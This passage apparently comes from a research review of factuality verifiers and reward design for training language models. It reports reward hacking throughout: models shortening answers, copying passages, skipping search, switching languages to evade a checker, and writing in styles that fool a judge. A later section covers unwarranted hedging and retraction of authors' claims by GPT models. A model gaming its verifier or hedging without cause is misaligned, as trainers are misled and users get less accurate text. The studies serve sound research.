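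In one example, chosen because the effect was large, MiniCheck's score for a sentence about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the researchers added the phrase. The sentence would still fail with a pass mark of 0.5, but a system that used the score as a reward would give it almost half the maximum.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency, hardly reacted to the phrases, but its own knowledge sometimes skewed its scores. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles that had been altered to support a false claim, and asked it to judge by the article alone. In 3.1% of cases, it still gave a higher score to a true claim that the article did not support. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases. The problem is small here, but it would matter most when the evidence is newer than the judge's training data.

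A judge can also reason correctly from incomplete evidence. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents from 1920, but when the assistant searched for them, the search tool fetched only 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the assistant nor a verifier that read the same output could tell that the list was incomplete.

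For the experiment, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, such as one claiming that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year. Three language models judged each answer against two descriptions of the same search result. The original description left out a limit on how much text the tool had searched, left out that a list was cut short, or presented an estimate as exact. The repaired description stated these facts. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements with the original description and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired one. A fourth fault, which arose because the archive numbered its documents and scanned pages separately, was harder to repair. Labelling the numbers reduced false acceptances only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

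In a further test, Jeffries took 46 false answers that AI agents had written from the original wording and varied both the question and the evidence. The table shows the share of judgements that accepted the false answer.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Neither change was enough by itself. A verifier asked whether the tool output supports an answer may reasonably ignore other facts, and one asked whether the answer is correct still needs those facts to judge it. Jeffries chose the cases, all from one archive, because their faults were already known, so the percentages do not show how common such faults are. The repaired wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, which may account for part of its effect.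 Web-based fact-checkers have a similar limit, since a judge that reads ten search results has no record of what the search missed.

### When every claim is true

Averaging the verdicts on individual claims can give a false text a perfect score, because the claims may be true of different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of "Dick Hanley" by Llama 2 13B that gives his birth year as 1936 and his year of death as 1970. The first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

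Text can mislead a fact-checker even when nobody designed it to. The researchers collected 500 names that several people share, gave each model Wikipedia passages found by searching for the name, and asked for a biography. They scored the biographies with D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's article. Human annotators gave Llama's biographies a FActScore of 94.8% and a D-FActScore of 78.4%. Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%, so Llama ranks higher on the first measure and lower on the second. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping the people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore gave Llama 86.4%, so it caught only part of the problem.

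True claims can also mislead when they are told in the wrong order. Suppose Mike hits Amy, Amy leaves him, and Amy later goes on a date with John. If a text puts the date first, Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story that followed the new order.

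The researchers measured how often a verifier scores a true summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.45%, and GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text at once, reached 64.23%. Their own method, DoveScore, was only slightly higher at 65.25%. DoveScore checks the events one by one and multiplies the share that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the story about Amy, moving the last event to the front reverses two of the three pairs, so the order score is 1/3 and the DoveScore falls from 100% to 33%.

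Later work has tested the same weakness in groups of models. In *Lying with Truths* (2026), truthful posts in a misleading order led models to false conclusions, which other models acting as judges then accepted. A follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), uses a monitor that accepts a conclusion only if it necessarily follows from a single accurate post. This strict rule would also reject a sound conclusion that depends on two posts together.

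### Which faults a generator might learn

Few of these studies trained a generator against the faulty verifier. Goyal's did, but its evidence for the drift towards famous papers is thin. Other training runs give clearer examples. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to produce a kind of output that led a language-model judge to pass wrong actions, and adding a style check stopped this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models also learn to exploit errors in rubric grading, and that a more accurate verifier reduces this but doesn't eliminate it.

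The scores for the constructed faults give some idea of what training would do. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a fault spreads when the generator already produces the texts that trigger it and those texts score higher. Obvious claims meet both conditions, since every model writes some and Mistral's obvious biographies scored 29 points higher on FActScore than its ordinary ones. The phrase "the document discusses" probably meets them too, because the researchers found it in summaries that already scored well.

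Mixing up namesakes is a less certain case. Llama did it without any training. Copying sentences from several people's articles is an easy way to collect supported claims, but a biography that keeps the people separate can score just as high. A reordered story has the same factual precision as the true version, so training on precision alone would neither teach a model to write such stories nor correct a model that already did.

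## Answers that score higher by saying less or something else

A generator can raise its score even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If the score depends only on whether claims are true, the generator can make fewer claims, or replace difficult claims with easy ones about a related subject. Researchers who used factuality scores as training rewards have seen both, and have tried several changes to the reward to prevent them.

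### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues, the Meta researchers who sped up VeriScore for use in training, designed their reward with both problems in mind. If VeriScore extracts T claims from an answer and finds support for F of them, the answer earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · W

where W is 1 if the answer beats a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

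The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. This prevents division by zero, but also favours longer answers when precision is equal. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, ten out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. Among the Clara Venning biographies, the one-sentence stub now scores 0.67, the same as the uncorrected draft, while the fully corrected version scores 0.89.

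This term still discourages doubtful claims. Adding a claim raises the expected value of F/(T + 1) only if the claim's chance of passing is higher than the current value. For example, if all ten claims in an answer are supported, adding an eleventh helps only if it has more than a 91% chance of passing.

The second term rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds a little less. At λ = 0.1, the term lowers the threshold for the eleventh claim from 91% to 82%. It can also reverse the ranking of two answers, as in this comparison between a short answer with no unsupported claims and a long one with ten.

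| Part of the reward | 10 of 10 claims supported | 40 of 50 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| F/(T + 1) | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| 0.1 × log(1 + F) | 0.240 | 0.371 |
| Total | 1.149 | 1.156 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, but the long one has a slightly higher total. At λ = 0.01, the short answer scores higher again, 0.93 to 0.82.

Neither term depends on the question, so a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to everything and do well on both. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

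The third term is meant to prevent this kind of drift. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better. If it picks the trained model's answer, the reward rises by μ.

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of the terms to see what each one contributes, and averaged the results over six question sets. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

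| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
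| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points but produced answers that GPT-4o rated lower than the originals. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factuality measures but lowered the win rate further. When the researchers read these answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

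When detail was weighted heavily, the drift returned despite the relevance term. The relative sizes of the terms may explain this. At λ = 0.1, going from 29 to 44 supported claims raises the reward by about 0.04, while a drop in the win rate from 54.4% to 45.7% lowers it by less than 0.01.

The researchers trained their main model with λ = 0, which meant no separate reward for detail. Rewarding precision alone still increased the number of supported claims, even though the same paper warns that this leads to much shorter answers. The 1 in the denominator may have helped. Answers had also become shorter at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning started from that model.

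Another experiment in the paper shows that preventing short answers is not enough. The researchers trained a model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had nearly the same length. The number of supported claims stayed above the untrained model's, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

VeriScore, an automatic metric, supplied both the reward and the final scores for these results, though in different implementations, and nobody checked the answers by hand. A sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows what the scores can miss. The untrained model had invented a founder and a number of annual visits, and the trained model left both out, which is a clear improvement. But it also gave the address twice and said that the hospital, which opened in 1736, "has undergone significant transformations", which would be true of almost any hospital that old.

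Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with much less training, only 400 steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, about a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. The run was too short to refute the original result, but it shows that precision and detail do not automatically improve together.

### Four checkers for medical answers

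*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares four verifiers, or "checkers", as part of the reward for a medical question-answering model. The model, Qwen2.5 7B, can search a library of medical texts before it answers. The checker then splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the passages the model retrieved.

An entailed claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. The average over all claims is φ, and the reward is

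R = b(1 + φ) + P

where b, between 0 and 1, measures the answer's format and its resemblance to a reference answer, and P is zero or a negative penalty for bad formatting. Full support doubles b, but it cannot rescue an answer for which b is zero.

Because φ is an average, an answer with a single safe claim can earn the maximum. Suppose an answer contains two entailed claims and one contradicted claim, all labelled with full confidence. Then φ is (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3, or 0.17, and deleting the contradicted claim raises it to 1. The rest of the reward did little to offset this incentive to say less. One component of b rewards length, but it reaches its maximum at 80 characters, and the reference answers are more than 500 characters long.

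When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. For example, when asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model answered only that it may not, but that one should avoid eating them. The checker extracted a single claim from this answer and passed it.

The researchers then tried to block each shortcut they found:

- A penalty for missing answer tags and for answers under 50 characters brought the average length back to 216 characters. But in 98% of cases the model now answered from memory without searching.
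- A bonus of 0.1 for searching raised the share of answers with a search to 96.6%, but the average length fell again, to 141 characters.
- A limit on the number of steps, set according to each question's estimated difficulty, was followed by a switch to Chinese in 64.4% of answers. The training data were in English, and so was the checker's prompt, which probably made contradictions in Chinese text harder to catch.
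- An instruction to answer in English, followed by retraining, removed the Chinese.

Ji and colleagues conclude that each fix exposed the next shortcut, but the same changes appeared in the same order in a run they tracked without any of the fixes. Answers became shorter around step 60, searches dropped off around step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140. The later shortcuts may therefore have come from further training alone, not from penalizing the earlier ones.

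A different checker failed because it labeled 97% to 99% of claims neutral, so φ was close to zero for every answer and GRPO had no differences to learn from. This checker chose the label to which Meditron, an 8-billion-parameter medical language model, gave the highest probability. One cause of the failure was that the system cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which often left only a sentence or two. With 768 tokens, the share of claims labeled entailed rose from zero to 35.7%.

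The table compares the models trained with each checker. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer.

| Checker used in training | Claims labelled as entailed | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.538 |
| Meditron | 0% | 0.599 |
| Small medical classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini to extract claims, Meditron to judge them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini for both | 86.1% | 0.591 |

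The model trained with the useless Meditron signal did as well as the best of the others. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of its claims to be supported, not far below the 86.1% for the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts. Much of the improvement over the untrained model must have come from other parts of the training, such as learning to produce answers in the required format.

Ji and colleagues argue that a checker with a moderate approval rate trains a better model than one that approves nearly everything. The evidence for this is weak. They trained each configuration with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. When they halved or doubled the weight on the medical classifier's verdicts, the BERTScore fell to 0.531 and 0.545, so small changes in the set-up shift the score by far more than that gap. The same classifier also approved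 85.3% of the claims of a different model, Qwen3 4B, but that model did not develop the full sequence of shortcuts. The paper also gives two different support rates, 53.2% and 93.0%, for one combination of model and checker.

The shortcuts themselves are harder to dismiss as chance, because a model that stops searching on 98% of questions, or answers most of them in the wrong language, has changed by far more than runs usually vary. It is not known how often other runs would learn the same shortcuts.

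### Paying only for an answer without errors

Both rewards so far give partial credit, so a model can raise its score by changing the mix of claims it makes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the verifier finds no error in the answer and 0 if it finds any.

The verifier, Qwen3 32B, reads the whole answer and looks for contradictions with eight passages from web pages that the researchers saved before training. It doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes it two to four times faster than a VeriScore reward. Under its instructions, neither leaving something out nor adding something the documents don't mention counts as an error.

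The second rule protects true but obscure statements, but it also accepts invented ones that no document contradicts. The draft biography of Clara Venning would earn 0 because her obituary gives a different birth year. If the generator changed only the year, the biography would probably earn 1 with the invented Darwin Medal still in it, because the obituary neither supports nor contradicts the medal.

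The reward also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21%. Adding a claim can never raise the chance of passing, so an answer that makes no claims is the most likely to pass.

What protects detail is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

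π₀(y) · e^(r/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model. All passing answers have r = 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. A detailed answer that passes keeps its odds relative to a short answer that passes, whereas a graded score would favour whichever scored higher.

Answers would still become shorter on average. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are short and the rest are long, and that 90% of the short answers pass but only 20% of the long ones do. Out of every 100 answers, 9 short ones and 18 long ones would pass. If training removed every failing answer, the share of short answers would therefore rise from 10% to a third. The model would give less detail on average, but it would not reduce all its answers to one sentence.

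The results for Qwen3 8B are similar. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model removed about 16 false or unsupported claims per biography rather than correcting them.

The table compares this reward with a VeriScore reward on the same model. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests, with an adjustment for length.

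| Qwen3 8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors slightly more than the VeriScore reward and did far less damage to the general quality of answers. But the VeriScore version apparently lacked the relevance term, and in the Meta experiments, rewarding precision alone had already lowered the win rate. So the comparison doesn't show that the binary reward is better than precision combined with relevance. The researchers also stopped training whenever the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, which helped preserve those scores.

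In a test of different KL penalty strengths, the model collapsed into very short, uninformative answers at β = 0.001 but still gave detailed ones at β = 0.003. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without collapsing, so the safe value probably depends on the model. Some factuality training omits this protection, as in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a version of GRPO with no KL penalty.

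Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested whether any binary score would work. When they turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a threshold of 50% precision, answer quality still declined. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model drifted towards less relevant facts. When they used ratings from 0 to 10 from their own verifier, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated higher. They conclude that the reward needs to be binary and to score the answer as a whole. Their reward also gives full credit for "I don't know", which matters most for short questions.

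Removing partial credit does not by itself stop a model from saying less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, under which an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported sentence. They trained Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The share of error-free answers roughly doubled in both, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen and from 19.4 to 8.6 for Llama. In early runs, the Llama model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

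### Penalising shortcuts or changing the reward

A developer who notices a shortcut can add a penalty for it or change what the training rewards. Penalties take few resources and are easy to understand. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) used two penalties when training models on multiple-choice medical questions. Some of the models' answers gave only the final choice in the section reserved for reasoning, while others put the reasoning in the wrong place. One penalty compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other counts the words before the reasoning section. The researchers report less reward hacking and good accuracy.

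Penalties like these cover only the forms of reward hacking that someone has already noticed. They also give the model something new to optimise, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns is true of every term added to a reward. In the medical checker study, the fully patched GPT-4o-mini system reached a BERTScore of 0.601, almost the same as the 0.600 that the small classifier reached without the extra patches.

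In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a model answered questions from supplied documents and was rewarded for how well the documents supported each answer. A copied sentence always has support, so the model learned to copy passages and nearly stopped writing its own text. Penalties failed to fix this, but a new reward worked better. With a KL penalty the model wrote less, and penalties for copying led to other shortcuts.

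The replacement rewards only supported sentences that the model writes itself. GRPO normally gives every word in an answer the answer's overall score, so a copied sentence becomes more probable whenever the rest of the answer scores well. The new method instead scores each sentence relative to all the sentences sampled for the same question. According to a separate checker, the model then copied less and wrote more supported sentences of its own.

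For answers that leave too much out, Wang, Yang and colleagues changed the reward to pay for specific content. Two language models wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged the lists. The coverage score C, between 0 and 1, depends mainly on the required points, and optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones. The combined reward is

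0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where G is 1 for an answer with no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if the answer beats the untrained model's.

Under this reward, an error-free answer that covers nothing earns 0.5. A complete answer earns 0.4 if it contains an error and 0.9 if it doesn't, before any bonus for beating the reference. The complete answer therefore has the higher expected reward if it has more than a 20% chance of being error-free. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the complete answer would never score higher than the empty one.

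The researchers also tested the checklist alone and an adaptation of the Meta reward, which adds small bonuses for supported sentences and relevance to G. The table shows the share of error-free answers and the coverage score for each version.

| Reward | Qwen3 4B: error-free | Qwen3 4B: coverage | Llama 8B: error-free | Llama 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.36 |
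| All-or-nothing | 41% | 0.33 | 51% | 0.16 |
| With bonuses for detail and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 50% | 0.22 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 15% | 0.53 |
| Combined reward | 27% | 0.50 | 38% | 0.46 |

General bonuses for detail and relevance preserved most of the coverage in Qwen but not in the Llama model. The combined reward improved both measures in both models but produced fewer error-free answers than the all-or-nothing reward. With the checklist alone, the models covered the most points and made the most errors.

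The coverage scores probably overstate the benefit of the checklist rewards, because the same procedure produced the checklists for training and for evaluation. A creative-writing test is a more independent comparison. Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21% to 29% with the combined reward and fell to 11% with the all-or-nothing reward. The Llama model's rate rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

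*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar checklist of verified facts that the model had learned before this training. Part of the reward is for recalling these facts, so the model loses reward if it omits one it could have stated correctly.

Whether a penalty is enough depends on where the shortcut comes from. A single instruction could stop the model answering in Chinese, a side effect that nothing in the task called for. But a reward that penalises errors but not omissions always gives the model an incentive to say less. In the medical study, the answers shrank again as soon as the researchers rewarded searching. The evidence favours fixing short answers by rewarding the missing content, though this requires a checklist for every question and gives no credit for useful facts that the checklist's writers did not think of.

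## Hedging, retracting and abstaining

A model can lower its risk of failing a check by shortening its answer to leave claims out, weakening a claim, saying that no one has established it, or declining to answer the question. Each of these is sometimes the right thing to do.

### Why a weak claim is hard to fault

Suppose the generator has to say when Clara Venning was born. "In the early 1920s" is true whenever "in 1921" is true, and also if she was born in 1922 or 1923. In general, if one claim implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. It is hard to say what evidence would refute "she may have been born in 1921". "The records do not establish her year of birth" is safer still, because it is a claim about the records, not about Venning.

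Weak wording is evasive unless the evidence calls for it. If a parish register gave a woman's birth year as 1921 and her obituary gave 1923, "in the early 1920s" would be a fair summary. If every source gave 1923, the same words would withhold a known fact from the reader. A verifier that checks only whether the evidence supports the claim will pass it in both cases.

### Measuring defensive writing

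*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to models that revise scientific papers. It defines defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a paper's claims without support in the material available to the model. The study used 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some compared the paper with earlier work or listed its contributions, and others analysed or discussed the results.

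Twelve models rewrote each paragraph: eight GPT versions from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Each model received the paragraph, a sentence about where in the paper it appeared, and a request to revise the paragraph to hold up under peer review.

The first measure counts ungrounded qualifications, sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the source. Such a sentence may state that the results do not show something, raise a doubt absent from the source, or limit a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the sentences. When the researchers planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs, it flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and 6% of the ordinary claims and limitations that the source mentions.

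The second measure tracks what happens to each of the authors' claims. The table illustrates the six possible statuses with an invented claim, "Our filter removes noise better than earlier filters."

| Status | What the rewrite might say |
|---|---|
| Kept | Our filter outperforms earlier ones at removing noise. |
| Strengthened | Our filter removes noise far better than any earlier filter. |
| Weakened | Our filter may remove noise better than earlier filters. |
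| Scoped | On the three datasets tested, our filter removes noise better than earlier filters. |
| Retracted | These results do not establish that our filter removes noise better. |
| Dropped | (The claim no longer appears.) |

Weakening and scoping are forms of hedging, and Liao and colleagues count them together as softening. A claim counts as retracted if the rewrite explicitly denies the authors' version of it, even if it accepts a narrower one. These labels are less reliable than the sentence labels. In a sample of 762 claims, the main labelling model labelled 11 as retractions and two other models labelled 17 each, mostly because they disagreed about where weakening ends and retraction begins. All three found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

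The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. GPT versions up to GPT-5.2 had at most 0.10, but GPT-5.5 had 0.29, GPT-5.6-sol 0.31 and GPT-6-astra 0.94. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek both had 0.05, and Grok had 0.23. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. For example, when the authors in one paper concluded that their system "is a general model", GPT-6-astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

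In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. GPT-6-astra again added the most qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. The sheet included every reported result, favourable or not, so missing results do not explain the qualifications.

### How the request changes the rewrite

Liao and colleagues then varied the request. The table gives the share of the authors' claims that two of the models softened or retracted.

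| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |

When asked only to polish the text, the models all added few or no ungrounded qualifications. The request that named a reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o added some. Requests that didn't mention reviewers also led to retractions and softening. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6-astra retracted 6.6% of the claims, about as many as under the peer-review request. When asked to make each claim as strong as the evidence warrants, it retracted 3.1% and still softened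 31%. Any request to check the claims seems to be enough to make a model soften or retract some of them, and the revision step of a fact-checking loop always includes such a request.

A further experiment came closer to such a loop. Each model reviewed the paragraph, listed its main weaknesses and revised it to address them, and did this three times. The instructions ruled out new experiments, results and citations. The table shows how many of the original claims the models retracted or dropped.

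| Model | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Dropped after round 1 | Dropped after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9% | 24% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol had retracted only 0.6% of the claims in single rewrites, so one round of self-criticism made a large difference. One paper had described its network as more stable, but the revision read "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When the models only polished the text three times, as a comparison, they retracted almost nothing.

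A model that cannot obtain new evidence can answer a criticism only by explaining, weakening, denying or deleting the claim, so some weakening was inevitable. But Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same restriction and retracted far less, so the restriction did not force the retractions. Claude's revisions still dropped almost as many claims as the GPT revisions did, and in later rounds they cited work published after the paper. When the researchers read 12 dropped claims, they judged only about a third of the deletions defensive. About half had resulted from turning the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

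### Whether the caution was warranted

A doubt with no basis in the paragraph may still be correct, because the authors may have overstated their results. To check, two doctoral students read the full papers and judged how GPT-6-astra had handled 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. The automatic labels marked 46 of the claims as retracted.

The students agreed that 20 of the claims GPT-6-astra had changed were overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and that all 20 changes were warranted. They agreed that four others were fully supported and that changing them was unnecessary. They both classed only 18 changes as retractions, far fewer than were labelled that way automatically, and agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary.

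One warranted retraction concerned a claim that a method for explaining a model's output worked better on some datasets because they were simpler. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparisons did not separate input length from other differences between the datasets, and nothing in the full paper did so either. An unnecessary change concerned a claim that the journal *eLife*'s summaries for general readers simplified the original articles more than other summaries did. GPT-6-astra wrote that authorship and length "alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores did establish it, but the model had seen only the paragraph containing the claim. A generator in a fact-checking loop could make the same mistake whenever a search misses the evidence for a true claim.

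The added qualifications fared worse. The students examined 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is accurate but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the original text had already limited the claim.

Automating this judgement would let a reward penalise only the unwarranted hedges. Liao and colleagues tried a language-model judge that compared each claim with the sheet of results. Two other students checked 40 of its labels. Both agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels, but with none of the 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels.

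### What automatic reviewers reward

The same researchers had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, review the paragraphs and score them from 1 to 10. GPT-6-astra's rewrites addressing a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions, and 1.84 points higher for soundness. The higher scores could be a fair response to more accurate claims, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites by four models. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12.

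The AI reviewers therefore rewarded the qualifications themselves, even though most of those the students checked were redundant. The shorter text may explain part of the fall, since scores dropped most where Grok had removed the most words. The reviewers criticised GPT-6-astra's rewrites for too much caution more often than its polished versions, but still gave the rewrites they criticised higher scores.

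Human readers reacted differently. Four doctoral students in computer science read 20 paragraphs, each in either the polished version or the one written for a reviewer, without being told where the texts came from. On a seven-point scale, they rated the versions for a reviewer lower for ease of reading (5.05, against 5.75 for the polished versions) and higher for the effort needed to understand them (3.60, against 2.55). The writers also seemed less certain to them, at 3.38 out of 5 instead of 4.35. Everyone answered all the comprehension questions correctly for both versions, so the extra caveats did not stop these readers from following the text. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and the two versions differed in more than their caveats.

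If a developer used such a reviewer's score as a reward, training would probably make redundant caveats more common. The newer GPT models could have acquired the habit this way, but Liao and colleagues observed only the finished models and state that they cannot tell which part of training led to it. The GPT versions also ran with different reasoning settings, and each rewrote each paragraph only once.

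### When "I don't know" pays

Abstention is easier to analyse than hedging because a system can give it a fixed reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p is greater than λ(1 − p), or

λ < p/(1 − p)

The same rule can be written as p > λ/(1 + λ), where λ/(1 + λ) is the accuracy the model needs before answering is worthwhile. With λ = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 if it is more than 90% likely. With no penalty, any guess is at least as good as admitting ignorance. The rule is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on pattern recognition.

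The rule only works if the verifier can sort every output into right, wrong or abstaining. An answer like "Probably in the early 1920s" does not fit neatly into any of these groups. If the verifier counts it as right, hedging earns the full reward while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the predicted threshold was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value, with two runs for each of the extreme penalties and one for each of the others.

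| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | "I don't know" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the threshold) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (0.8 times the threshold) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times the threshold) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (4 times the threshold) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

The run with a penalty of 2.93 was above the threshold but kept answering. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right about 75% of the time, and its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed this level within 40 steps. Most of this gain was probably real improvement rather than a result of abstaining on the hard problems, because accuracy also rose from just over 70% to 79% in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. As in the bluffing experiments, improvement during training can make up for starting slightly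 on the wrong side of the threshold.

At a penalty of 9.38, the model would have needed 90% accuracy, but it reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. The harsh penalty taught it to abstain on everything, even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Ideally, a model would apply the rule to each question separately and keep answering those it finds easy.

### The cost in right answers

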